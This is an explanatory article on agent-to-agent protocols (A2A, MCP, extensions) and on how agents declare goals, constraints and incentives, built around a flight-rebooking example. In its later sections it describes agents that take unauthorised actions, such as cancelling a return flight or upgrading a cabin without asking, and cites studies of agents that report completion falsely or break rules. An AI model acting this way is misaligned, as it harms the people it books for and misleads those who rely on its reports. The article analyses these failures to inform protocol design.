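# What AI agents declare about their goals to other agents: communication protocols, agent cards and task descriptions

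## Agents that hand work to other agents

An AI agent is a program that chooses its own steps towards a task it has been given. Most current agents run on a large language model, which reads the request, picks an action such as searching a database, reads the result and picks the next action. A program that receives the request "get me to Lisbon by Thursday lunchtime" and works out which prices to look up is an agent, but a website that returns a flight's price when a traveller types in the flight number is not. Ehtesham, Singh and colleagues (2025) define agents similarly in *A Survey of Agent Interoperability Protocols*, as autonomous software that takes in its environment through inputs and acts on it through outputs to achieve designated goals.

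Agents now pass parts of their work to other agents, often ones that a different company built and runs. They communicate through protocols, which are shared rules for the form and order of messages. Google published one such protocol, Agent2Agent (A2A), in 2025. In an A2A exchange, a client agent requests the work and a remote agent does it. These roles last only as long as the exchange, so a remote agent that cannot do the whole job can become the client of a third agent. The person or organisation an agent acts for is called its principal.

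A2A lets developers describe in detail how to reach an agent and what it can do, but gives them very few ways to state what either agent is trying to achieve. This gap matters most when the two agents act for different principals.

### Why agents from different developers need a protocol

Two programs from the same company can share a database, and the same engineers can usually read the code of both. Programs from different companies have neither advantage, so before one can send the other a request, their developers have to agree on where to find the remote agent, how the client proves its identity, what form a request takes, how the remote agent reports progress on an hour-long job, and what happens when it needs an answer halfway through. Without a common standard, developers have to repeat this for every pair of agents, which means 45 pairs if ten agents must all work with one another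 and 4,950 if a hundred must. With a common protocol, each developer writes one interface.

A2A Protocol's *What is A2A?* gives the example of a user's assistant planning an international trip, which has to coordinate separate agents for flights, hotels, local tours, and currency and travel advice. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026), engineers in supply chains and financial services repeatedly had the same difficulty, and the connections between agents cost more than the agents themselves. The foundation promotes the protocol, so it has an interest in saying this, but the number of possible pairs does grow faster than the number of agents.

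Computer scientists worked on this problem long before language models. KQML, a message language from 1993, gave each message a type, such as "tell" or "reply". FIPA-ACL, which the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents ratified in 2000, also tied each type to exact conditions on what the sender believes and intends. Ehtesham and colleagues attribute its limited adoption to verbose encodings and the work of maintaining shared formal vocabularies. In *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI* (2025), Petrova, Puzikov and colleagues argue that the main bottleneck was the agents of the time, which lacked the general reasoning to make such standards worth adopting. Today's protocols set the message format and largely leave the receiving language model to interpret requests written in ordinary words.

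### A2A and MCP

Anthropic launched the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 to connect agents to tools and data. The owner of a database or a booking system sets up an MCP server for it, and an agent with an MCP client can see which functions the server offers and call them. A2A, which Google announced on 9 April 2025, connects one agent to another. Ghumare's guide for programmers, *A2A v1.0* (2026), repeats the distinction in the A2A specification's appendix that MCP standardises how an agent uses a tool, while A2A standardises how one agent delegates work to another. An agent can use both protocols. For example, a travel agent that accepts a job over A2A may well query the airlines' booking systems over MCP.

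An agent needs to understand the caller's goal in a way that a tool does not. A tool has named functions with fixed arguments, and the caller does the planning. A fare system, for example, can return the fare for a flight without any information about why the caller needs it. An agent takes over some of the planning. It receives a request in ordinary language, chooses the steps, and may ask a question or decline the job. How well it chooses the steps depends on what it takes the goal to be. The first design principle in Google's *Announcing the Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* is that agents should be able to collaborate even when they share no memory, tools or context, and that the protocol should not limit an agent to being a "tool".

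*Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (Rijo, 2026) breaks an exchange into roughly five steps. The client agent fetches the remote agent's agent card, a machine-readable file normally kept at a standard web address. The client learns from the card what the remote agent offers and how to log in. It then sends a message, which can contain text, files or structured data. The remote agent either answers at once or opens a task, which is a record of the work with its own identifier. The task passes through states such as "working", "input required" and "completed". The remote agent returns its outputs as artifacts, such as a document or a booking record.

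On 23 June 2025, Google handed its A2A protocol to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit body that hosts open software projects. Amazon Web Services, Cisco, Microsoft, Salesforce, SAP and ServiceNow joined Google as founding members. In Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026), Rao Surapaneni, a vice president at Google Cloud, recalls that the hypothesis behind A2A was that customers were deploying agent systems from several providers and all of those agents would need to work together. Version 1.0, the first stable specification, came out on 12 March 2026.

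On 17 August 2026 the Agentic AI Foundation announced that A2A was joining it. The foundation launched in December 2025 under the Linux Foundation and also hosts MCP. Its backers include Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI. The foundation argues that A2A should have a neutral owner because its supporters include direct competitors, who would not all keep supporting a standard that one of them controlled.

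The latest stable release in November 2026 is 1.0.1. Its successor, 1.1, has reached the release-candidate stage, the last round of testing before publication. Ghumare warns that almost everything in guides from 2025, including his own, is now wrong about individual fields.

### The neighbouring protocols

IBM launched its Agent Communication Protocol (ACP) in March 2025 as a general way for agents to exchange messages over ordinary web requests, and the project merged into A2A that August. The Agent Network Protocol (ANP) lets agents find and authenticate one another without a central intermediary. It uses decentralised identifiers, a web standard for identities that do not depend on a central registry. ERC-8004, a draft proposal of August 2025 for the Ethereum blockchain, defines three public registries for agents' identities, feedback on agents, and the findings of independent validators.

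Kang and Diponegoro (2026), in *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols*, reduce the purpose of each protocol to a question: what an agent can do (MCP), which agent can handle a task (A2A), how agents exchange messages (ACP), how a message reaches the right agent (ANP) and which agents deserve trust (ERC-8004). They focus on collective decisions and find that none of the five protocols provides for voting. They do not discuss the fact that none of the five questions covers what either party to a job is trying to achieve. *InterSAGE* (2026), which proposes a further protocol, takes the compatible view that existing designs overwhelmingly favour mechanisms for finding other agents, exchanging messages and invoking tools.

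Meta and the AI company Sierra are developing a Personal Agent Protocol for consumers' agents that deal with companies. In The Paypers' *Meta and Sierra develop AI agent protocol*, Tony Bates, head of the partner company Genesys, says that brands need a trusted way to know whom an agent represents, what it may do, what its intent is and how to work with it securely. Of these needs, the design that The Paypers describes addresses permission most fully. A customer signs in and decides whether her agent may only read her account or also change it.

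### The remote agent as a closed box

A2A's designers chose to treat the remote agent as opaque. The client agent sees what the remote agent returns and the states that the task passes through, but not the remote agent's reasoning, memory or tools. Ghumare adds that the underlying model and the internal plan also stay hidden. Version 0.2.1 of the A2A Protocol specification, from the protocol's first months, already included the aim of letting agents achieve users' goals together without access to each other's internals.

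*What is A2A?* gives two reasons for this: intellectual property protection and security. A travel company would rather not show competitors how its agent ranks fares, and a client that never sees the agent's internal tools cannot leak their details. Hiding these internals also lets the developer of a remote agent replace its model or rewrite its tools without requiring changes to any client, as long as the messages keep their form.

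Opacity also has drawbacks. Eon, a cloud data company, put three specialist agents of its in-house assistant behind A2A. In the Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production*, Eon's team reports that the protocol did not carry the identity of the person asking, or enough provenance (a record of where an answer came from) for a second person to check the answer. This is one company's experience, and the team would choose A2A again. Still, a client or a remote agent might reasonably need both kinds of information, and providing them would not require revealing an agent's reasoning.

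Opacity also limits the remote agent, though discussions of it usually take the client's point of view. The remote agent cannot see the client agent's memory or the conversation in which the principal explained what she needed. It has only the message and whatever context the client agent chose to attach.

The opacity principle means an agent does not have to expose how it works, but it does not forbid the agent from stating its goals. A travel-booking agent could declare that it aims to get a passenger to Lisbon by a certain hour, and that it earns commission on some of the flights it sells, without revealing its code. It is harder to say whether the client agent should believe such a declaration, because it cannot inspect the booking agent's workings to check.

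### A trip to Lisbon

Suppose an employee asks an AI assistant from developer A to have her trip rebooked because a meeting in Lisbon has moved to 14:00 on Thursday. She must arrive by 12:30, will spend at most 600 euros, and wants to keep the same cabin class unless she approves a change. The assistant passes the job to developer B's AI travel agent, which earns commission from one airline.

The employee is the principal here, her assistant is the client agent and the travel agent is the remote agent. The travel agent also works for the business that runs it, and the commission gives that business a reason to prefer one airline's flights. This is a normal arrangement, as human travel agents have long worked on commission, but it means that both agents can do their jobs competently and still favour different bookings.

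Over A2A, the assistant could read the travel agent's card and send it a message, and the travel agent would open a task. If the only seats on flights landing before 12:30 are in another cabin, the travel agent can pause the task in the "input required" state. The assistant can then put the question to the employee and send back her answer. When the task is finished, the assistant receives the state "completed" and a booking record.

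Each agent lacks some relevant information. The assistant cannot see which flights the travel agent considered and dropped, or whether the commission affected their order. The travel agent cannot see the employee's calendar. If the assistant's message reads "rebook Thursday's flight to Lisbon, arriving by 12:30, for up to 600 euros", the travel agent has a deadline and a budget, but it lacks the cabin rule and cannot tell that the deadline is there because of a 14:00 meeting. If it then finds a much cheaper flight that lands at 12:45, it cannot judge whether the employee would want to hear about it.

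The assistant could have put all of this in its message, and the travel agent could have mentioned the commission in its reply. A2A allows both, because a message can contain any text, but it has no agreed place for such statements and no agreed meaning for them. What should each agent tell the other about its goals?

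## What current agent cards and tasks can declare

An agent card describes an agent in general, while messages and the task record hold the details of a particular job. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* gives the version 1 schema for all three, which specifies the fields each may contain and the type of value each field takes.

### The fourteen fields of an agent card

An agent card has 14 top-level fields, of which eight are mandatory.

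| Field | Mandatory | Contents | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| `name` | Yes | The agent's name | Free text |
| `description` | Yes | What the agent is for | Free text |
| `skills` | Yes | What the agent can do | Mostly free text |
| `supportedInterfaces` | Yes | Addresses, transport methods and protocol versions | Structured |
| `version` | Yes | The agent's version number | Short label |
| `capabilities` | Yes | Optional features, such as streaming, and a list of extensions | Structured |
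| `defaultInputModes` | Yes | Formats the agent accepts, such as plain text | Structured |
| `defaultOutputModes` | Yes | Formats the agent returns | Structured |
| `provider` | No | The organisation behind the agent and its web address | Structured |
| `securitySchemes` | No | Available login methods | Structured |
| `securityRequirements` | No | Login methods a client must use | Structured |
| `signatures` | No | Digital signatures on the card | Structured |
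| `documentationUrl` | No | Link to documentation | Link |
| `iconUrl` | No | Link to an icon | Link |

Ordinary code can handle most of these fields. A client program takes the first interface in the list that it supports and checks whether the agent offers streaming. It is harder to check in code whether the agent suits the job, because that depends on the description and skills. Developers write these in natural language, so a language model usually has to read them.

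According to the schema's comment on the description field, the field helps users and other agents understand the agent's purpose. The example given is "Agent that helps users with recipes and cooking." Purpose here means what the agent is for in general, so the recipe agent's card would be the same whether a cook wants to lose weight or use up leftovers.

Each skill must have an identifier, name, description and list of keywords, and the developer can add example requests. Google Cloud defines skills as "a more focused set of behaviors that the agent is likely to succeed at". An older card schema that Google Cloud also hosts has "highly likely" instead of "likely". Neither version has a field for how often the agent succeeds or for what counts as success, so a travel agent that gets 60% of rebookings right could describe the skill in the same words as one that gets 99% right.

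Ghumare points out that an agent deciding where to send work will read the skills, and he describes the example requests as closer to product copy than to documentation. Developers therefore have a commercial reason to make their agents' skills sound broad. A signature on the card lets a client check who issued it and that nobody has altered it, but it isn't evidence that the agent can do what the card lists.

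### A card for the travel agent

Developer B could publish this card for the travel agent in the Lisbon example:

```json
{
  "name": "B Travel Agent",
  "description": "Searches, books and changes flights for business travellers.",
  "version": "2.3.0",
  "provider": {
    "organization": "Developer B",
    "url": "https://travel.example.com"
  },
  "supportedInterfaces": [
    {
      "url": "https://travel.example.com/a2a/v1",
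      "protocolBinding": "HTTP+JSON",
      "protocolVersion": "1.0"
    }
  ],
  "capabilities": {
    "streaming": true,
    "pushNotifications": true
  },
  "defaultInputModes": ["text/plain", "application/json"],
  "defaultOutputModes": ["text/plain", "application/json"],
  "skills": [
    {
      "id": "rebook-flight",
      "name": "Flight rebooking",
      "description": "Moves an existing booking to another flight.",
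      "tags": ["flights", "rebooking", "business travel"],
      "examples": ["Move my Thursday flight to an earlier departure."]
    }
  ]
}
```

The card uses nine of the 14 fields and leaves out the login details that a real booking service would need. It does not mention the commission that the travel agent earns from one airline. Developer B could mention it in the description, but a client program comparing several travel agents would have no commission field to check. The program would need a language model to read each description, and it still could not distinguish an agent that earns no commission from one whose developer had left the commission out.

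The card cannot hold the goal of a particular job, because the developer publishes the card before the job exists. Cards change so rarely that the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* recommends letting clients cache them. A standing fact such as a commission arrangement therefore suits the card, but the employee's 12:30 deadline has to go in a message. Some agents offer logged-in clients an extended card, which may list more skills but has the same 14 fields.

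### What the remote agent learns about its client

The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* requires A2A servers, its term for remote agents, to have an agent card, but it does not require clients to have one. A client can be any application that sends requests for a user or another system, so it does not have to be an agent.

The employee's assistant might have a card anyway, if it also accepts work from other agents, but the request that opens a task has no field for the sender's card. The travel agent receives the message, the assistant's login credentials, the protocol version, and optional settings such as the formats the assistant can accept. The credentials identify an account, which may belong to the employee, her employer or developer A.

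Each message also has a role, which shows only its direction. `ROLE_USER` marks every message from a client to a remote agent, and `ROLE_AGENT` marks every message the other way. A sentence the employee typed herself gets the same role as her assistant's paraphrase of it, or a request that a third agent wrote without her knowledge. The travel agent therefore cannot tell from the role whether "keep the same cabin class" is the employee's own rule or the assistant's guess.

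The client can thus read about the remote agent before it reveals anything, while the remote agent has only the request to go on.

### The rebooking request as a message

The assistant could send the employee's request in this form:

```json
{
  "message": {
    "messageId": "msg-001",
    "role": "ROLE_USER",
    "parts": [
      {
        "text": "Please rebook the traveller's Thursday flight to Lisbon. Her meeting there has moved to 14:00, so she must arrive by 12:30. Spend at most 600 euros. Keep the same cabin class unless she approves a change."
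      },
      {
        "data": {
          "arriveBy": "2026-11-19T12:30:00Z",
          "maxPrice": { "amount": 600, "currency": "EUR" },
          "cabinChange": "ask"
        },
        "mediaType": "application/json"
      }
    ]
  },
  "configuration": { "returnImmediately": true }
}
```

One part of this message gives the whole request in text, and the other repeats the limits as structured data. A2A defines the `data` field but none of the names inside it. The assistant's developer made up `arriveBy`, `maxPrice` and `cabinChange`, and another developer might have chosen `latestArrival` and `budget`. The travel agent's language model would probably work out what the names mean, but the protocol doesn't require the agent to treat 600 euros as a limit.

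The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* includes a much barer example of a flight booking. The client's entire request is "Book me a flight". The remote agent pauses to ask for the origin and destination, and the client answers San Francisco and New York. The example never gives a date, a price or a reason for the trip. These omissions are understandable because the example is meant to show how a task pauses for input, but a developer who copies it gets no pattern for stating a goal.

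### From request to final state

The assistant sends its request with the `SendMessage` operation. The travel agent opens a task and returns the task's record to the assistant. A context identifier groups related tasks and messages, so a later request about a hotel can belong to the same conversation.

The specification is inconsistent about how long the assistant then waits. In its section on sending messages, the operation returns immediately, but in its section on settings, it waits by default until the task ends or pauses. Ghumare treats waiting as the default and suspects that this setting causes many of the timeouts developers see on long jobs. The request above sets `returnImmediately` to true because the travel agent might need an hour and an answer from the employee.

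From here the task moves through a fixed set of states:

| State | Meaning | In the Lisbon example |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted | The remote agent has acknowledged the task | The travel agent has the request |
| Working | The remote agent is processing the task | It is searching for flights |
| Input required | The task is on hold until the client supplies information | The only seats that arrive in time are in another cabin |
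| Authentication required | The task is on hold until someone logs in or gives permission | The airline wants the employee to log in before it changes her ticket |
| Completed | The task has finished successfully | The travel agent returns a new booking |
| Failed | The task has ended with an error | The airline's payment system is down |
| Canceled | The task has stopped before completion | The meeting moves again and the assistant calls off the job |
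| Rejected | The remote agent has decided not to do the task | The travel agent does not handle this airline |

A ninth value, "unspecified", covers a task whose state is unknown. The technical names are longer, such as `TASK_STATE_WORKING`. Guides from 2025 use shorter state names and call the sending operation `tasks/send` or `message/send`, as a comparison table from the Agentic AI Foundation shows.

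"Authentication required" can also mean that an agent needs a person's approval before it does something destructive. This is one of the specification's own examples, and it could include cancelling a ticket. The travel agent has to explain what authorisation it needs, unless the two sides have already agreed the details. The assistant can then ask the employee or, if it is itself working for another agent, put its own task on hold and pass the request up the chain. The specification recommends sending the resulting login or permission directly to the agent that asked for it, so that agents in between do not see it. The travel agent decides when to pause. The assistant can ask in its message for a pause before any ticket is cancelled, but it has no field for requiring one.

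In A2A, an agent can mark a task "rejected" either because it cannot do the work or because it will not. A travel agent would report the same status if it had no access to the airline's bookings or if it turned the job down because the only suitable flight earned no commission. The remote agent can explain why in a status message, but A2A has no list of reasons to choose from.

The final states also do not show what has happened to the traveller. Suppose the travel agent cancels the employee's old ticket and then cannot pay for the new one. She now has no seat, but the task ends as "failed", just as it would if the agent had never touched the old ticket. Similarly, a client can ask to cancel a task at any time before it ends, and the remote agent tries to comply, but the "canceled" state does not show whether the agent has undone the changes it had already made.

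### Who decides that a task is complete

The remote agent marks its own task as "completed", and nothing in A2A compares the result with the request. In the sample server that Ghumare walks through, the program reports "working", runs the agent, returns whatever it produced as an artifact without checking it, and reports "completed" with the text "Done!". A careful developer would add tests to this "hello world" program for beginners, but the client would receive the same state with or without them.

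If the travel agent books a flight that lands at 12:45, it can still report the task as completed. The assistant may notice the mistake, but it cannot object within the task, because a remote agent must return an error for any message sent to a finished task. *Life of a Task* explains that the client, here the assistant, must start a new interaction in the same context and refer back to the old task. The old task remains marked "completed", and A2A has no state for a result that the client has accepted or disputed.

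### Results and progress

The remote agent should return its results as artifacts and use messages for questions and updates. An artifact has an identifier, one or more parts, and optionally a name and description. For the Lisbon trip, the artifact might contain the booking record as structured data and a boarding pass as a file. The assistant can then compare the arrival time with 12:30 itself, if the travel agent included the time in a form the assistant can read.

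A client can follow a task in three ways. It can poll, asking for the task's current state at intervals. Polling works almost everywhere, including behind a firewall that blocks incoming connections, but it wastes requests when nothing has changed. The client can also open a stream, a connection it keeps open while the remote agent sends updates in order. Or it can register a web address where the remote agent sends push notifications, which suits a rebooking that waits hours for the employee to answer a question. The remote agent must try to deliver each notification at least once, and the client has to handle duplicates.

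All three deliver state changes, status messages and artifacts, but none has a field for whether the goal still looks achievable. If the last cheap seat before 12:30 has just sold out, the task can remain in "working" while the agent tries alternatives, and the assistant will find out early only if the agent mentions it in a status message.

A client that loses its connection and opens a new stream can miss status messages sent in the meantime. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* warns against relying on messages to deliver critical information. If the travel agent disclosed its commission in a status message, the assistant might never receive it.

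The same weakness affects the client's instructions. The remote agent decides which messages to keep in the task's history, and the history may not include messages from before the task opened. The cabin rule could therefore be missing from the only record both agents can consult. An assistant that may later need to show what it asked for should keep its own copy.

### Declarations that have no field of their own

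The Lisbon request involves several kinds of information about goals for which A2A has no dedicated field.

| What an agent might declare | Nearest place in A2A | What goes there |
|---|---|---|
| Intended outcome | Text of a message | Anything the client writes, with nothing to mark the outcome |
| Acceptance criteria | `acceptedOutputModes` in the request | Formats that the client can accept |
| Constraints | Structured data in a message | Any values, under names that the sender makes up |
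| Principal | Login credentials, or `provider` on the card | The calling account, or the company behind the remote agent |
| Incentives | Description on the card | Anything the developer decides to mention |
| Side effects | Artifacts | Outputs that the remote agent returns |

A2A lets an agent set some acceptance criteria for the form of a result. The assistant can state that it accepts structured data but not images. In one of the specification's examples, a client asks for a list of its open IT tickets and attaches a template, in the message's metadata, that gives each ticket a number and a description. A program could check the reply against that template, but a similar check on a booking would not catch the wrong day if all the expected fields were present.

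Side effects are easy to overlook because artifacts cover only what the agent returns. Moving the outbound flight might cancel a seat reservation, use up a voucher or change the return flight. A good travel agent would list these changes in its booking record, but an artifact that omits them is just as valid.

Free text is the simplest way to convey any of this and needs no prior agreement, but it leaves some ambiguity. "She must arrive by 12:30" might mean that the plane must land by 12:30 or that she must have left the airport by then. Structured data makes the time exact but doesn't settle which event it refers to. Most A2A records also have a metadata field, an open-ended set of names and values for additional context.

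Anything outside the plain text may not reach the part of the remote agent that plans the work. In the sample server that Ghumare presents, the program extracts the text of the incoming message and passes only that to the agent. A deadline in the structured data or the metadata would reach the server but not the agent. The assistant's developer cannot tell from the card whether the travel agent has the same limitation. The card can list `application/json` among the accepted formats, but it does not show how the agent uses the named fields in the data.

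A developer also cannot simply add a new field called `outcome` next to `parts` in the message. Under the specification, programs should ignore fields they do not recognise, so that older software keeps working when the protocol grows. The travel agent would most likely ignore `outcome` and process the rest of the message.

### How MCP describes tools and tasks

MCP, the protocol that connects agents to tools, is more explicit than A2A about the inputs it needs. A tool's definition has a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema for its inputs. If an airline offers a tool for changing bookings, its developer can make the latest arrival time a required input and specify that it must be a date and time. The calling agent can then check its request before sending it. An A2A skill lists the formats it accepts but has no field for the information it needs, so an A2A agent may have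 to pause and ask where the traveller is going.

MCP also lets a tool's developer add hints about side effects, such as that the tool only reads data or that it may delete something. These hints are the developer's own claims, and under the MCP specification clients must not trust them unless they come from a trusted server. A client can still use them to decide when to ask a person before a destructive step. A2A's skill descriptions have no equivalent field, although a remote agent that rebooks flights can do at least as much damage as a single tool.

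The MCP project added tasks as an experimental feature in November 2025 and moved them into an extension in 2026. They let a client start a long operation and collect the result later. In the 2025 version, a task could be working, waiting for input, completed, failed or cancelled. The lack of an equivalent to A2A's "rejected" state fits a tool's narrower role. An MCP task tracks the progress of a call and, like an A2A task, has no field for what the caller hopes to achieve.

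### Extensions

Developers who want a dedicated place to state a goal in A2A can write an extension, an addition to the protocol with its own specification and a web address as its identifier. According to the A2A Project's *Extension and Protocol Binding Governance*, anyone may publish an extension independently.

The remote agent lists the extensions it supports under `capabilities` in its card. The client names the ones it wants to use when it sends a request, and puts the extra information in the metadata, filed under the extension's address. With a made-up extension for outcomes, the assistant's message could include these lines:

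```json
"extensions": ["https://example.org/ext/outcome/v1"],
"metadata": {
  "https://example.org/ext/outcome/v1": {
    "outcome": "The traveller's flight lands in Lisbon by 12:30 on Thursday",
    "maxPriceEur": 600,
    "askBefore": ["cabin change"]
  }
}
```

The extension would give the names inside the metadata published meanings. Its specification could define `maxPriceEur` as a limit that includes all fees, and could require the remote agent to pause before any step listed under `askBefore`. The extension could not make `outcome` a regular field of the message, because the A2A Project's 2025 documentation rules out adding fields to the core records.

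*Extensions in A2A* describes several kinds of extension. Some only add structured information to the card, such as facts about compliance with data protection law. A standard statement of commissions could be added this way, which would let a client compare travel agents without interpreting their descriptions. Other extensions restrict what a message may contain. The A2A Project's example is a healthcare extension that requires agents to encrypt patient information and put it in a standard medical format. An extension could similarly require clients to include an outcome in every request that opens a task. Other extensions add new operations, such as searching past tasks.

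Each extension on the card can have a "required" flag. If the flag is true, the client must understand the extension and follow its rules, and the remote agent must return an error to any client that does not declare support for it. A travel agent could use the flag to refuse every request without a structured outcome. However, it would also turn away every client whose developer had not heard of the extension, so the flag is risky for an agent looking for customers.

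Only the remote agent can set the flag, because the flag is part of its card. The assistant, which knows what the employee wants, has no corresponding way to require the travel agent to observe an extension. If the assistant requests a version that the travel agent does not support, and the extension is optional, the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* recommends that the travel agent ignore the extension and proceed. The job could then go ahead without the price limit and end as "completed". To avoid this, the assistant has to read the card first and use another agent if the extension is missing. An artifact can also list the extensions that contributed to it, so the assistant can check afterwards.

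An extension's version number is normally part of its address. A developer who makes an incompatible change has to choose a new address, and an agent must not fall back to an older version on its own. If one agent supports only version 1 of an outcome extension and another supports only version 2, they may therefore have no structured way to exchange outcomes.

The A2A Project divides the extensions it hosts into an official tier, whose repository names begin with `ext-`, and an experimental tier, whose names begin with `experimental-ext-`. In May 2026 it created `experimental-ext-oid4vp-auth`, which is listed in ecosyste.ms (2026), an index of open-source software. Judging by its name, this extension deals with authentication through digital credentials, and so with who an agent is.

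Google's *A2A Extensions* describes a traceability extension that has the remote agent return a structured log of the steps it took. Each step is a single operation, so developers can find where an exchange between agents went wrong. In the Lisbon example, the log could show that the travel agent queried two airlines and booked with one of them. It would not contain the arrival time the employee needed, so someone reading only the log could not tell whether the booking was useful to her.

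The *A2A Extension* of AP2, a protocol for payments by agents, comes closer to stating a goal. It lets a client send a shopper's intent as structured data, including whether she must confirm the basket and a plain-language description of what she wants to buy.

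## Declaring an outcome and reporting an action

Agents report actions when they log their steps in A2A's traceability extension, and they declare an outcome when they state the shopper's intent in the AP2 extension. A travel agent can log its steps accurately and still make a booking that is no use to the employee, or it can get her to Lisbon on time by steps she would have forbidden.

### Goal, constraint, plan, action report and result

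In *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, Foster (2026) contrasts agents with ordinary software: "A process executes a program; an agent pursues a goal." Foster describes a goal as a desired future state, which people often express in ordinary language and leave partly unspecified.

Goals are easy to confuse with three other things. They differ in whether they concern the state of the world or the agent's actions, and in whether they come before or after the work:

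| | Before the work | After the work |
|---|---|---|
| State of the world | Goal: the employee has a seat on a flight that lands in Lisbon by 12:30 | Result: she has a seat on a flight due to land at 11:50 |
| Actions | Plan: search two airlines, hold a suitable seat, change the ticket | Action report: "I searched two airlines and moved her to the flight that lands at 11:50" |

A constraint has no cell of its own because it applies throughout the work. The employee's price limit and her cabin rule are both constraints. The final booking shows the price, but if she ends up in business class, it doesn't show whether anyone asked her about the cabin or whether she agreed to it.

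*AM-Bench* (2026), a study of agents that receive incomplete instructions, gives some evidence that goals and constraints serve different purposes. Agents completed fewer tasks when the goal was unclear and broke more rules when the constraints were unclear. They also seldom asked for clarification of the constraints, so a client that omits the cabin rule should not expect to be asked about it. *AM-Bench* advises users to specify whether they want a diagnosis, a proposed change or an applied change. An assistant that asks a travel agent to "sort out Thursday's flight" could reasonably get an explanation of the clash, a suggested flight or a new ticket.

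Plans and action reports are also easy to mix up, since both list steps. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (Sharma and Shah, 2026) proposes a design that records what agents planned separately from what they did. In this design, a plan does not authorise anyone to carry it out. If the travel agent planned to hold a seat before cancelling the old ticket but cancelled the ticket first, the difference shows up only if both records exist.

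### A test and a claimed sequence

The distinction can be put more exactly. Let $S$ be the set of possible states of the world. A run is everything that happens during a job, from the starting state to the final one:

$$r = (s_0, a_1, s_1, \ldots, a_n, s_n)$$

Each $a$ is an action and each $s$ is a state. A goal is a set $G$ of acceptable final states, and a constraint is a set $C$ of permitted runs. Declaring an outcome means publishing $G$ before the work starts. The job achieves the outcome if $s_n$ is in $G$, and it satisfies the constraint if $r$ is in $C$. An action report is a claim that the actions were $a_1, \ldots, a_n$ and no others.

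An agent that declares an outcome sets a test that many sequences of actions could pass, while an agent that reports its actions describes one sequence and claims that it occurred.

A declared outcome and a reported action do not imply each other. If the employee holds a seat on the 11:50 arrival, the assistant still cannot tell how the travel agent got it, because several sequences of actions end in that state. The same action can also end in different states. Asking the airline to move her to the earlier flight gets her a seat if one is left and changes nothing if the flight is full. Someone who knew the starting state and the exact effect of every action could work out the result from a true report of the actions, but the assistant knows neither, and the report may be false.

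*Who Holds the Pen?* (2026) documents agents that claimed to have finished before the state required by their instructions was in place. It recommends letting an agent only propose that a job is complete and having separate software decide whether to record it as complete. In A2A, the remote agent both proposes completion and decides whether to record it.

In older agent communication languages, an agent could ask another to make something true, using KQML's "achieve", or to perform an action, using FIPA's "request".

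### Four ways a booking can turn out

Outcomes and actions can each go right or wrong independently:

| | Permitted actions | Forbidden actions |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome met | The agent moves her to the flight that lands at 11:50, in the same cabin, for 480 euros | The agent gets her onto the same flight, but in business class, without asking her |
| Outcome missed | The agent finds no seat within her limits, leaves her old ticket alone and tells the assistant | The agent pays 750 euros for a flight that lands at 12:45 |

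A client that checks only the outcome would treat the two bottom cases alike, although the agent that left the old ticket alone did nothing wrong and preserved her options. Foster argues that an agent can behave correctly and still miss its goal if its decisions were reasonable given its information and resources. The client would also treat the two top cases alike, unless one of its tests covered the cabin.

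Now suppose the only suitable seat costs 690 euros. The employee's flight home on Friday is a separate, refundable booking. The travel agent cancels it, puts the 150-euro refund towards the new ticket and charges her 540 euros. She will land at 11:50 on Thursday, in the same cabin, for less than 600 euros. The new booking meets every criterion she declared, but she no longer has a flight home.

Nobody had told the travel agent to leave her other bookings alone. She could have added "change nothing else", but no agent could follow that literally, since any booking charges a card and takes a seat. If she had listed forbidden changes instead, she would have had to anticipate the Friday flight, and even a longer list would have missed something.

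The alternative is to list what the agent may do and treat everything else as off limits. *Toward a Science of Intent* (Armesto and Kolb, 2026) defines an agent's "delegation envelope" as the set of actions it may take without asking. In the paper's example of a rebooked trip, an agent may hold a fare and draft a notification, but needs approval to buy a ticket. Cancelling the Friday flight would fall outside such an envelope because nobody had listed it.

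Even a list of permitted actions can fail when the agent combines them. Armesto and Kolb give the example of an employee who may draft payment instructions and may approve payments, but may not do both for the same payment. Similarly, an AI travel agent might have standing permission to cancel refundable bookings and to buy flights. The agent harms the employee it books for when it cancels a booking to pay for a flight, so the rule has to cover the sequence of actions.

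They call a failure "misclosure" when the result looks good by ordinary standards but was not properly authorised or rested on the wrong evidence or method. The unrequested upgrade is one example, and the cancelled Friday flight is arguably another.

In *Beyond Task Completion* (2026), Cao, Driouich and Thomas of the travel technology company Amadeus measured how often agents reach the right outcome in the wrong way. They tested GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 on τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves a simulated customer under written company rules. The tasks covered airline bookings and online shopping, and each agent attempted every task four times. A language model read the transcripts and checked six things, including whether the agent followed the rules, described them correctly and did what it claimed to have done.

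| Airline tasks | Successes by outcome alone | Successes with no violation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 40% | 9% |

Across both halves, between 27% and 78% of a model's successes included at least one violation. Telling a customer the wrong refund rule counts as a violation, and a trivial slip disqualifies a success as fully as a serious one, so this range is not the share of bookings that agents made by forbidden means. Forbidden actions made up 24% to 35% of the violations in the airline cases, depending on the model. The team checked all 131 airline cases by hand and confirmed about 94% of them, so the language model's errors explain little of the effect. All three agents ran on models from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

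### Goals without a simple final test

The definition above assumes that a job ends and that someone can then look at the final state, which isn't true of some ordinary requests.

The employee might ask her assistant to keep her on a flight that lands before her first meeting, however often the flight or meeting moves during the week. This goal has no final state, so the test should apply to the whole run. Whenever the meeting or flight changes, a suitable booking must be back in place within an hour. Foster borrows two terms for such conditions from temporal logic. A safety property requires that something bad never happens, and a liveness property requires that something good eventually does.

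A goal stated as a condition on runs looks much like a constraint, but the two differ in who can break them. An airline can break the goal by cancelling a flight and leaving the employee without a suitable booking for a whole day, even though the agent did nothing wrong. Only the agent can break the constraint that it must ask her before changing the cabin. A2A handles upkeep goals awkwardly, because the task has no end point and has to stay in "working" for as long as the employee keeps travelling.

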